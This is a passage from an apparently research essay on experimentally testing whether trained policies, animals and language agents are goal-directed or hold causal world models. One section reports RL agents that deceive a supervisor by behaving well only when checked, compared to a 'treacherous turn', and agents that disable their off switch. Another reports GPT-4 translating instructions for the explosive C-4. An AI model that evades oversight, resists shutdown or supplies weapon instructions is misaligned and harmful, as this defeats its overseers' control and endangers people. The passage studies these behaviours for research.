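By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but in general not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. They see this as an insight into simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

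Training drives p, the reflex robot's probability of pressing, towards 1 in the intact building and towards 0 in one with a cut wire, where its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1p. An experimenter who trained robots in both buildings would find the arrow from the wire to the rule, although neither p nor the training algorithm contains a variable for the door. The same is true of the one-parameter learners that Krueger and colleagues bred to cooperate, since selection would stop favouring cooperation if rewards no longer depended on the previous move.

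An experimenter can easily credit the policy with this adaptation by mistake, because the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the graph. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. If the graph includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Similarly, a graph that includes the policy but not its training process will make the policy look like the part that adapts.

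Adding variables to the causal model can show more precisely which part of a system adapts. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward for each action, and an actor uses those estimates to pick actions. When the experimenter changes how actions affect the environment, the actor's best rule stays the same if the critic's rule is held fixed, but if the critic can adapt, its estimates change and the actor follows them. So in the causal graph, the direct arrow from the environment goes to the critic.

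A recommender system is a less obvious case. Suppose designers build a model of the user from past clicks, then train the recommender to maximise the clicks that model predicts. If users started to react differently to what they saw, the click data would change, then the user model, and then the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system can influence its users in a goal-directed way, which an earlier analysis of the same design had ruled out. But the policy adapts because the designers collect new data and retrain, so the trained recommender need not contain any information about how users' opinions change.

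### Retraining, further training and giving notice

An experimenter who wants to know whether the robot's pressing adapts to a cut wire can proceed in three ways:

| Protocol | What can change after the cut | What it shows if the robot stops pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | All the weights | The training process responds to the wire |
| Continue training | The weights, starting from their trained values | The trained policy and further updates together respond to the wire |
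| Freeze and inform | Only the policy's inputs and memory | The policy connects the notice with not pressing |

Retraining compares two different policies, neither of which has had to adapt to a changed mechanism, so the reflex passes this test easily. The comparison is still useful for checking that the policy exploits the dependency at all. If robots trained with a dead wire also learned to press the switch, opening the door would not explain the pressing, and the experimenter should look for another benefit, such as coins from the switch.

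Continuing the training at least starts from the policy in question. The speed of adaptation might seem informative, since a policy with separate forecasts might need to correct only one of them, whereas the reflex changes slowly at first. At p = 0.99 the reflex's expected reward has a slope of about −0.001, compared with −0.025 at p = 0.5, because a robot that nearly always presses rarely finds out what happens if it doesn't.

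But speed also depends on the learning algorithm's settings. Suppose the comparing policy moves its forecast for a press a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. The forecast starts at 1 and has to fall below 0.6 before the robot stops pressing, which takes about 16 presses on average. If the forecast moves only a thousandth of the way each time, stopping takes about 1,600 presses. The policy represents the dependency equally well in both cases, so fast adaptation is evidence of a forecast only if reflexes trained with comparable settings adapt more slowly.

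If the policy's weights are frozen before it receives notice that the mechanism has changed, further training can't explain a change in its behaviour. The notice could be a warning lamp, a written message or a memory of recent failed presses. The original reflex has no inputs, so it can't respond to the notice and fails the test. A policy that passes must contain something that links the notice to the action, but that link could still be a habit. If dead wires came with a red lamp during training, the robot may have learned not to press when the lamp is red, without estimating what a press would do.

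A failure is also hard to interpret, because the policy may be unable to use the notice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure can reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a remedy by Everitt and colleagues, who first measure a system's capabilities in controlled settings and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities. For the robot, this would mean checking separately that it can read the lamp and that it can walk past the switch.

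### Changes that training doesn't pick up

Even the training process doesn't adapt to every change that affects reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study cases where the action executed can differ from the one the policy chose. For example, a human supervisor may step in, or a damaged motor may fail to carry out a command. They write P_A(a | π, s) for the probability that action a is executed in state s under policy π. When nothing alters the chosen action, this is the policy's own probability of choosing a.

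Three of the algorithms they compare learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Each update moves this value towards R + γQ(s′, a′), where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. The algorithms differ in their choice of a′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy, whether or not it is the one that happens.
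- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next.

The equations that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa solve don't include the overrides. If every action keeps occurring in every state, both algorithms end up with the policy that would be best without overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but chooses its current action as if that action were certain to happen. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, searches for whole policies with a high total reward, so it accounts for every kind of override.

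Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment with three states. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. But when the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment:

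| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy also selected a policy that exploits a dependency without representing it. A policy for this environment needs only one preferred action in each of three states. It doesn't need a model of the supervisor, and the algorithm that found it used only the total reward of each policy. Its behaviour still looks like a plan to deceive the supervisor, and Langlois and Everitt compare it to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly.

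Q-learning shows the opposite risk. It learns the values of the actions correctly but never adapts to the supervisor, even though it loses most of the available reward as a result. An experimenter who varied only the supervisor's behaviour might conclude that the system doesn't adapt to consequences at all. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same kind of problem and draw an arrow from the override mechanism to the decision rule, because ignoring overrides is generally suboptimal. But a Q-learner violates their assumption that agents respond optimally, so experiments on it wouldn't reveal this arrow.

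What an agent learns can depend as much on how its designer records events as on the events themselves. Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky too if the training data recorded the action the agent had chosen instead of the random one that replaced it, even though the whisky would have the same effects.

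### Inferring intentions from adaptation

If adaptation reveals what a system responds to, it might also reveal what the system is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to have the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. The robot gets 0.9 for pressing and would get 1 for not pressing if the door were guaranteed to be open, so a robot that maximises reward presses in order to open the door. If pressing also makes a click, the click is a side effect, because guaranteeing a click without a press would still leave the robot with only 0.5.

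This version of the definition depends on the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect, which are hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a system intended an outcome if it adopts a different policy once the experimenter guarantees that outcome. (The full definition also covers sets of outcomes and excludes ones that aren't needed to explain the change.) They prove that the two versions agree if the system maximises expected utility under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. That is a strong condition, and a separate theorem by Richens and Everitt addresses whether it already implies an internal causal model.

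Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places took the coin and no longer headed for the end, so they conclude that it intended to get the coin.

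The negative conclusion is safer than the positive one, because an agent's actions can change while its policy stays the same. An agent that sees a coin beside it and takes it may only have learned to move towards coins. Similarly, a robot with the closed-door reflex doesn't press if somebody guarantees that the door is open, but it still follows the same rule. The formal definition compares policies, while an experiment on a frozen system usually shows only a change in its actions.

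Ward and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their tests of the language model GPT-4, where they assume that the model has adapted its policy if the meaning of its reply changes. In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and continued if the user had mentioned an apple.

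These tests follow the freeze-and-inform protocol, with the prompt as the notice. Such a notice can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A useful control would name C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it. The apple in the banana test is a similar control, because it changes what the user says without achieving the goal.

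### Measuring goal-directedness without mechanisms

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that *Discovering Agents* never properly defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes there. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent if the modeller labels the cheese's position as a mechanism and none otherwise, although the causal structure is the same. The objection also applies to the closed-door reflex. A change in the door's state can look like a new mechanism to which the robot adapts, or like a new input to a fixed rule. Kenton and colleagues offer the practical guide of treating lasting changes as mechanisms and changes within one trial as object-level, but the modeller has to apply it.

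MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the method for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for being hard to use in practice. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given utility predicts its actions. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. They then pick the one that best predicts the observed policy π. For a single decision D with n options, the score is

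MEG(π) = max E[log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n)],

where π′ ranges over those most random policies and the average is over what π actually does. The second term subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues also computed the score in CliffWorld, a grid in which wind can blow the agent towards a cliff. As they made a good policy more random, its score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero. For optimal policies, the score was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Easier goals generally gave lower scores, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it when many policies can reach it.

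This avoids the need to label mechanisms, but it can't distinguish a reflex from a policy that compares forecasts, because the score depends only on what a policy does in the environment where it is measured. Without a camera, both versions of the robot always press, which is the only optimal action, so both score log 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two actions.

It is also ambiguous which goal to attribute to a system. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property. We can likewise ask whether the robot presses to open the door or just to earn reward. An experimenter can partly answer this by breaking the link between the press and the door while leaving the rewards for deliveries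 unchanged.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the training environment, but they leave this to future work. Testing a finished policy this way would require keeping its weights fixed, because a score measured after retraining would describe a different policy.

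## What can edits to the environment reveal about a frozen policy?

Psychologists studying rats faced the same problem that the robot poses. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food, or because getting food in the past reinforced the pressing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the lever works and the rat wants the food. Experimenters therefore change something after training and watch what the rat does next. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour using two such changes. Outcome devaluation makes the reward worth less to the animal. Contingency degradation delivers the reward whether or not the animal acts, so acting no longer makes the reward more likely.

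### Spoiled food and free food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats in two experiments to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received a second type of food regardless of what they did, on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation with the earned food within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in a control group. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

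The control group rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation, because both groups had learned to dislike a food. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the lever had produced the disliked food. The rats must therefore have stored something that connected the lever with a particular food.

Testing without food matters for a similar reason. If presses had still produced the spoiled food, the rats could have learned from those bad experiences to avoid the lever, without knowing what a press produces. Without food, pressing declines in both groups, but the rats can connect their new aversion to the lever only by remembering what it used to produce. Freezing a policy's weights already prevents some of this relearning. If the policy has a memory, though, the experimenter should also hide the results of its actions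 during the test or count only its first choice after the edit.

Rats often fail the test after long practice. They keep pressing for food they would refuse if offered it, which researchers call a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments on when this happens. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit if the lever works throughout a long session. But when the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, rats still passed the test after roughly 1,054. The predictability of the reward mattered. Rats that could earn food during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned food during only half the tones did not, even though the experimenters had matched the number of rewards.

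Habits were also reversible. Rats that pressed out of habit in one box became sensitive to devaluation again in a different box. An unexpected meal of an unrelated food just before the test had the same effect. Bouton concludes that the habit suppresses the earlier knowledge without erasing it. If a trained policy can likewise contain both a habit and a set of forecasts, a surprising edit might change which of them controls its behaviour. An experimenter who finds sensitivity after such an edit should then hesitate to conclude that the forecasts were guiding the policy before the edit.

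Contingency degradation leaves the food attractive and changes what a press achieves. In a typical rat protocol, from *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any second produces a pellet with probability 0.05. The experimenters then also deliver a pellet with probability 0.05 in every second without a press. Pressing and waiting now pay equally well, so

P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

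On its own, a drop in pressing is weak evidence that the animal has a model, because an animal that kept only a running average of the reward for each action would also become indifferent. The protocol therefore uses two levers, in separate sessions, that earn pellets of different flavours. The free pellets have the same flavour in both sessions, so they match only one lever's pellets. An animal that tracked only the amount of food would reduce its pressing equally on both levers. If the tested animal mainly reduces its pressing on the lever whose flavour it now gets free, it must know which flavour that lever produces.

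The rats still receive food while they adjust, however, so the procedure is closer to a mechanism intervention with continued training than to a test of a frozen policy. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* describes a version for people, who, unlike rats, can also report their causal judgments. Participants could press a key to earn 25p rewards in two-minute blocks, and in some blocks the reward was just as likely without a press. After each block, they judged how far pressing had caused the rewards. According to the title, the patients' behaviour dissociated from their knowledge of what pressing did. The robot with idle forecasts shows the same dissociation, since it predicts the door correctly but never uses the prediction.

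Passing a devaluation test also doesn't require a step-by-step model. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early studies changed only the value of the reward, so a successor representation could also explain the results. A successor representation stores how often each later situation follows from the present one, without the intermediate steps. The robot's could record that a delivery follows a press with probability 1 and follows no press with probability 0.5. If a delivery becomes worthless, multiplying both numbers by its new value gives zero, so the robot has no reason to press. But suppose the robot learns, somewhere away from the switch, that the door now jams when its motor runs. A policy that forecasts each step can combine this with its knowledge that the switch starts the motor, and predict that pressing will no longer help. The numbers in a successor representation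 stay at 1 and 0.5 until the robot tries the switch again. Changing the links between situations is therefore a stricter test than changing the reward, although the stored numbers still carry some information about what a press does.

### Habits that imitate planning

Devaluation usually provides one informative test per animal, because the animal starts learning as soon as the test begins. Researchers who wanted thousands of informative choices turned to the two-step task. On each trial, a participant first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while action B leads to *b* 70% of the time and to *a* otherwise. In the state they reach, the participant makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The reward probabilities for these second choices drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the participant has to keep learning.

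The rare transitions distinguish model-free learners from model-based ones. Suppose someone chooses A, reaches *b* through a rare transition and wins. A model-free learner, which only strengthens rewarded actions, becomes more likely to choose A again, while a model-based learner, which plans using its knowledge of the transitions, becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to *b*.

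Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, asked which other learners would behave like the planner. They simulated the original task and a reduced version with clearer incentives. In the reduced version, the common transition has probability 0.8 and there is no second choice. One of the two states gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these reward probabilities swap every 50 trials.

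One of the simulated learners, which they call reward-as-cue, treats the end of the last trial as a signal for the next choice. It learns a fixed rule with four entries: choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and choose B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. It doesn't predict where either action leads. After a choice of A, the three learners lean as follows:

| What happened after A | Model-free learner | Planner | Reward-as-cue |
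|---|---|---|---|
| Reached *a*, reward | A | A | A |
| Reached *b*, reward | A | B | B |
| Reached *a*, no reward | B | B | B |
| Reached *b*, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. A fixed habit can therefore show the pattern that researchers had treated as the signature of planning.

The rule also earns enough reward for training to find it. Whichever state the learner reaches, the outcome indicates the better action with probability 0.8. The better action is rewarded with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other with probability 0.32. Within a block, the rule earns an average of 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61, and the misleading outcome just before each swap lowers the overall average to about 0.60. In the simulations, the ordinary model-free learner reached 0.594 at its best settings and the planner reached 0.649. On the original task, the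 two scored 0.558 and 0.557, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage to planning there.

The reward-as-cue rule can be distinguished from the planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas the influence of earlier trials on the planner fades gradually. But Akam and colleagues also built a latent-state learner that doesn't rely only on the last trial. It estimates which state currently gives more reward, updates the estimate after every outcome and uses a fixed rule to turn it into an action. Its behaviour looked very similar to the planner's, and it earned rewards about equally often. Fitting mathematical models to the large simulated datasets could still distinguish the two, but Akam and colleagues expected this to be harder with real data.

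Like the closed-door reflex, the latent-state learner uses information about the current state of the world but does not forecast where A or B will lead. Mice may learn this way. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave mice a two-step task and either activated or inhibited their dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived. Many theories hold that these neurons strengthen rewarded actions, but neither manipulation changed the mice's later choices, even though real rewards affected those choices strongly. This suggests that the mice treated a reward as evidence about a hidden state of the task.

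The analysis itself can also make a learner that does not plan look like a planner. In the simplest statistical test on the reduced task, the ordinary model-free learner also seemed to respond to the transitions, although its updates ignored them. It was more likely to choose correctly when its estimates strongly favoured one action, and correct choices more often led to the combinations of transition and outcome after which a planner would repeat its choice. The learner then repeated its choice because it already favoured that action. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice had been correct removed the effect.

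Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b*. A reward in *a* then no longer identifies the better action, and the four-entry rule fails. A planner that updates its transition estimates adapts easily, but a habit could adapt too if its hidden states were richer. Either state can be the more rewarding one, and the transitions can run in either direction, which makes four combinations with one correct action each. A learner with enough practice could store those four responses. The simulations in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* use a version of the task in which a cue marks each reversal. The cue makes the change easy to detect, but it also gives a habit a convenient signal to respond to.

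### What can a frozen policy notice?

The same trade-off affects every edit to a trained policy's environment. A frozen policy samples its action from a distribution π(a | o, h), where o is its current observation and h is its memory. If an edit changes neither o nor h before the policy acts, the distribution stays the same, whatever the network contains. A hidden cut to the robot's wire therefore can't distinguish the comparing policy from a reflex.

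Rats can miss an edit in this sense even when the edit is to their own hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then made them less hungry and tested them with no pellets delivered. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. The rats apparently had to learn that the pellets were less enjoyable in that state. Without the comparison to rats that had this experience, an experimenter might have mistaken the other rats' persistence for a habit.

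A signal such as the red lamp lets the robot detect an edit, but if the robot saw the lamp beside dead switches in training, it may simply have learned a response to the lamp. Some edits, such as propping the door open, are themselves signals the robot has seen in training.

A completely unfamiliar signal is no better, since the robot may have no way to know what it means. The experimenter needs a signal whose meaning the policy has learned without learning how to respond to it at the switch. The devaluation experiment has this structure. The rats learned that the lever produced the food, and later learned to avoid the food with no lever present. Nobody had rewarded them for leaving the lever alone, so they had to combine the two things they had learned.

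Suppose a red lamp means that the power is off, and in training a robot has seen it lit only beside lifts and conveyor belts that then stood still. The experimenter now lights it beside a door switch. If the robot doesn't press the switch, it may have worked out that pressing would do nothing, or it may have learned to leave all machines alone under a red lamp. A second switch that opens its door by a mechanical lever can distinguish these explanations, provided the robot has used both kinds. If the robot has worked out that the lamp means the power is off, it should still press the mechanical switch under the red lamp.

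### Edits in matched pairs

The mechanical switch is an example of a control edit, which changes what the policy sees but leaves the dependency alone. The reverse control changes the dependency and leaves the appearance alone. Suppose the robot's camera can follow the cable from the switch to the door. The experimenter could then compare four edits:

| Edit | What the robot sees | Does a press still open the door? | What a policy that uses the dependency should do |
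|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the door's cable in the open | A severed cable leading to the door | No | Stop pressing |
| Cut a similar cable to a bell | A severed cable leading to the bell | Yes | Keep pressing |
| Repaint the switch | A new colour | Yes | Keep pressing |
| Cut the wire inside the wall | Nothing new | No | Press at first, then stop if it remembers failures |

The difference between the matched edits, P(press | bell cable cut) − P(press | door cable cut), measures how much the robot's response depends on which cable was cut. Suppose the robot presses 98% of the time normally, 20% of the time when the door's cable is cut, and 25% of the time when the bell's cable is cut. Only 5 percentage points of the 78-point drop after the door edit depend on which cable it was. The rest is a reaction to cut cables in general, so the door edit alone would overstate the robot's response to the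 lost dependency.

Repainting the switch tests whether the robot relied on an irrelevant feature. If it stops pressing a green switch because it has only ever seen red ones, its failure under other edits may also come from confusion about unfamiliar images. The hidden cut is a check on the experiment. It should not affect the robot's first choice, so if pressing drops immediately, the robot must have detected some sign of the cut, perhaps the absence of the motor's hum.

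Matched pairs only partly solve the problem of familiar signals. If training included many severed cables, some to doors and some to bells, the robot could have learned a separate response to each. The experimenter therefore has to know what the training environments contained, or train the policy with some combinations deliberately left out.

### The brake light and the coin

Two well-known experiments on trained networks show what edits to appearance can reveal. The first concerns imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, without any reward. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on during braking. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, without looking for pedestrians. It would appear competent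 on the recordings but fail to brake for a pedestrian on the road, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input, for example as a number drawn on the screen of an Atari game. Networks with this information imitated the recordings well but played worse than networks without it. They called the mistake causal confusion, because the network relies on an effect of the action as if it were a cause. To fix it, they trained one network to work with many subsets of the inputs, then chose among the subsets by consulting the expert or by trying the resulting policies in the game.

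Covering the dashboard light can reveal that a driving policy depends on a cue that is useless on the road. Responding to the wrong variable is a different failure from having no model of what braking does. A policy that passes the test may simply depend on a better cue. For example, it could brake by reflex at the sight of a pedestrian, without a model of what braking does.

The other experiment is the CoinRun study that Ward and colleagues later analysed in terms of intention. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it while still avoiding obstacles. They called this goal misgeneralisation because the agents remained skilful but no longer did what the reward was meant to encourage.

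This edit is a good test because the coin stays visible and still gives the same reward. The agents' failure to go for it is evidence that their behaviour depended on the end of the level or on moving right. The failure doesn't show whether they forecast where a jump would land, because they could have dodged obstacles using either learned reactions or forecasts. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

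Another environment in the same work is closer to a devaluation test. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. The training levels contained more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. A policy that valued keys for opening chests should not have collected the surplus.

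### The same view after different experiences

In these experiments, the edit changes what the agent sees at the moment of choice. A policy with a memory allows a tighter comparison, because the experimenter can give it different experiences and then show it exactly the same scene. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, builds a measure on this idea. A policy shows behavioural dependency if, for some observation o and two memory states h and h′,

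π(· | o, h) ≠ π(· | o, h′).

To measure how much earlier experience affects the policy's actions, the experimenter chooses two earlier experiences and one fixed observation o\*, then records how often the policy takes each action when it sees o\* after each experience. The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the earlier experience makes no difference and 2 if the two cases have no actions in common.

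Galozy tested this in a grid world with two possible goals, only one of which is rewarded in each episode. The agent can find out which by taking a detour that carries a small penalty. One policy takes the detour and goes to the right goal, so d = 2. A shortcut policy always goes to the same goal, so d = 0. When that goal was rewarded in 90% of episodes, the shortcut policy got a high return. When it was rewarded in only 10%, the shortcut policy's return collapsed, while the policy that took the detour did about as well as before.

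A short argument explains why some distance is necessary. Suppose the two situations require different actions at o\*, and a wrong action costs at least Δ. If d = 0, the policy has the same probabilities in both situations. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two situations then add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than a half. In that situation the policy loses Δ/2 or more on average. More generally, if d is at most ε, the return in the worse situation can be no higher than

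V_max − (Δ/2)(1 − ε),

where V_max is the highest possible return. The bound matters only for distances below 1, and a large distance doesn't guarantee good performance, since a policy could react to its memory in exactly the wrong way.

Further training can shrink the distance while the score stays high. In Galozy's task, a network sees one bit of information, then a period of distractions, and must then choose the matching action while the screen is uninformative. Galozy trained networks with both values of the bit equally common until d exceeded 1.90, then continued training with one value in 98% of episodes. Their return under this imbalance stayed close to the best possible, but the distance fell to an average of 1.37 over ten runs, and performance on the rare value got worse. With a milder imbalance of 60%, the distance ended at 1.94. The drop was similar in networks with 32, 64 and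 128 units, so lack of capacity does not seem to be the reason. Experimenters should therefore test the final weights, because a policy that used its memory halfway through training may have partly stopped doing so.

The measure rules out a reflex to the current view, but it does not by itself show that the policy forecasts, because the rule "repeat the bit" solves the matching task and produces a distance of 2. To test for the robot's dependency, the two experiences would have to differ in whether a press had worked. In one, the robot sees a person press the switch and the door open. In the other, the person presses and the door stays shut. In both cases, the robot then stands at the switch with the same closed door in view. A large distance would show that it uses evidence about the wire, but a robot trained on many such scenes might have learned to copy successful presses and avoid failed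 ones, which would be a reward-as-cue habit with a different cue.

### Devaluation for language agents

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a devaluation test on language agents (language models that act through text commands). They interrupted agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx", left everything else unchanged and allowed the agents to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. The household figure was 99.7% when recent events suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf, and 28.9% when the next step was unclear.

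A model that acts without a stated goal isn't necessarily acting out of habit, though. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the goal was missing, reasoned that it had presumably selected grey curtains for a reason, and bought them. The purchase was reckless, but it was based on an inference about what the user wanted.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Liu and colleagues replaced the original task with a complete new one for which the recorded next action was wrong, and checked that a suitable course of action existed. For example, if the recorded action was to click blue and the new task is to choose red from the several colours on the page, clicking blue counts as persistence. They fine-tuned seven models on recordings of completed tasks and tested them at intervals. In most settings, the models repeated the unsuitable action more often as training went on. One model trained by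 reinforcement learning also persisted more at the end of training than at the start. These results closely parallel those from overtrained rats, because the old action has lost its value and practice makes it harder to give up.

Restating the task did not always make a model follow it. Liu and colleagues trained one model on examples that restated the task before giving an action. In a later test, it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer. They also tried a training penalty for becoming less sensitive to a change of task than before fine-tuning. This reduced persistence even on goals absent from training, and it raised one model's average success on new kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. Neither result shows whether the models predicted the effects of their actions. An agent that clicks red when asked for red may only be matching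 a word in the request to a word on the page.

Reversing the payoff of a learned action seems closer to a test of contingency, provided the agent cannot learn from the new payoff during the test. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), 150 simulated agents settled into a preferred state over 300 steps, and the experimenters then made that state harmful to them. All of them abandoned it, after a median of 152 steps. But the agents received the new penalties throughout and kept adjusting their tendencies, so they could have changed course through trial and error. Adams and Dickinson prevented this kind of relearning in their rats by withholding food during the test.

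Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a design that follows the animal experiments more closely, though they have not yet run it. A language-model agent learns from reward which response to give to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change, and tests both copies without feedback. If a strong habit makes the agent keep responding for that outcome, only the copy trained longer should do so, and it should still correctly report which response earns which outcome. If the agent keeps responding because it never learned the outcomes properly, both copies should do so, and both should do badly on questions about the outcomes.

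Language models need an extra control because their training text describes habitual behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber add a "told copy", which reads an account of the training history but doesn't go through the training. If it shows the same pattern, the description alone could have produced the result. They expect that the behaviour predicted by the habit explanation may also be predictable from text, so their most informative test leaves the input unchanged and silences the pathway from cue to response inside the network. If a habit had been overriding the agent's knowledge, the agent should then stop working for the worthless outcome.

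## Does success under altered dependencies or new goals prove an internal model?

A policy could succeed even under matched edits to the environment without an internal model, because training may have taught it a separate response to each edit. This explanation becomes less plausible as the changes become more varied. Two theorems, one for altered dependencies and one for new goals, show that if a policy performs well enough across a wide enough range of changes, anyone who can query it can work out a model of the environment from its choices, without looking inside the network.

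### A doctor with two treatments

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the theorem about altered dependencies in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Levine (2026) illustrates their method in *Math for AI Safety* with an agent that chooses between two treatments.

Suppose an infection is either viral or bacterial. An antiviral cures only viral infections, and an antibiotic cures only bacterial ones. A doctor can't tell which kind a patient has, and scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. A vaccine may change how common each kind is, and the experimenter wants to know what the doctor's choices imply about that change. Let p be the probability that a vaccinated patient's infection is viral.

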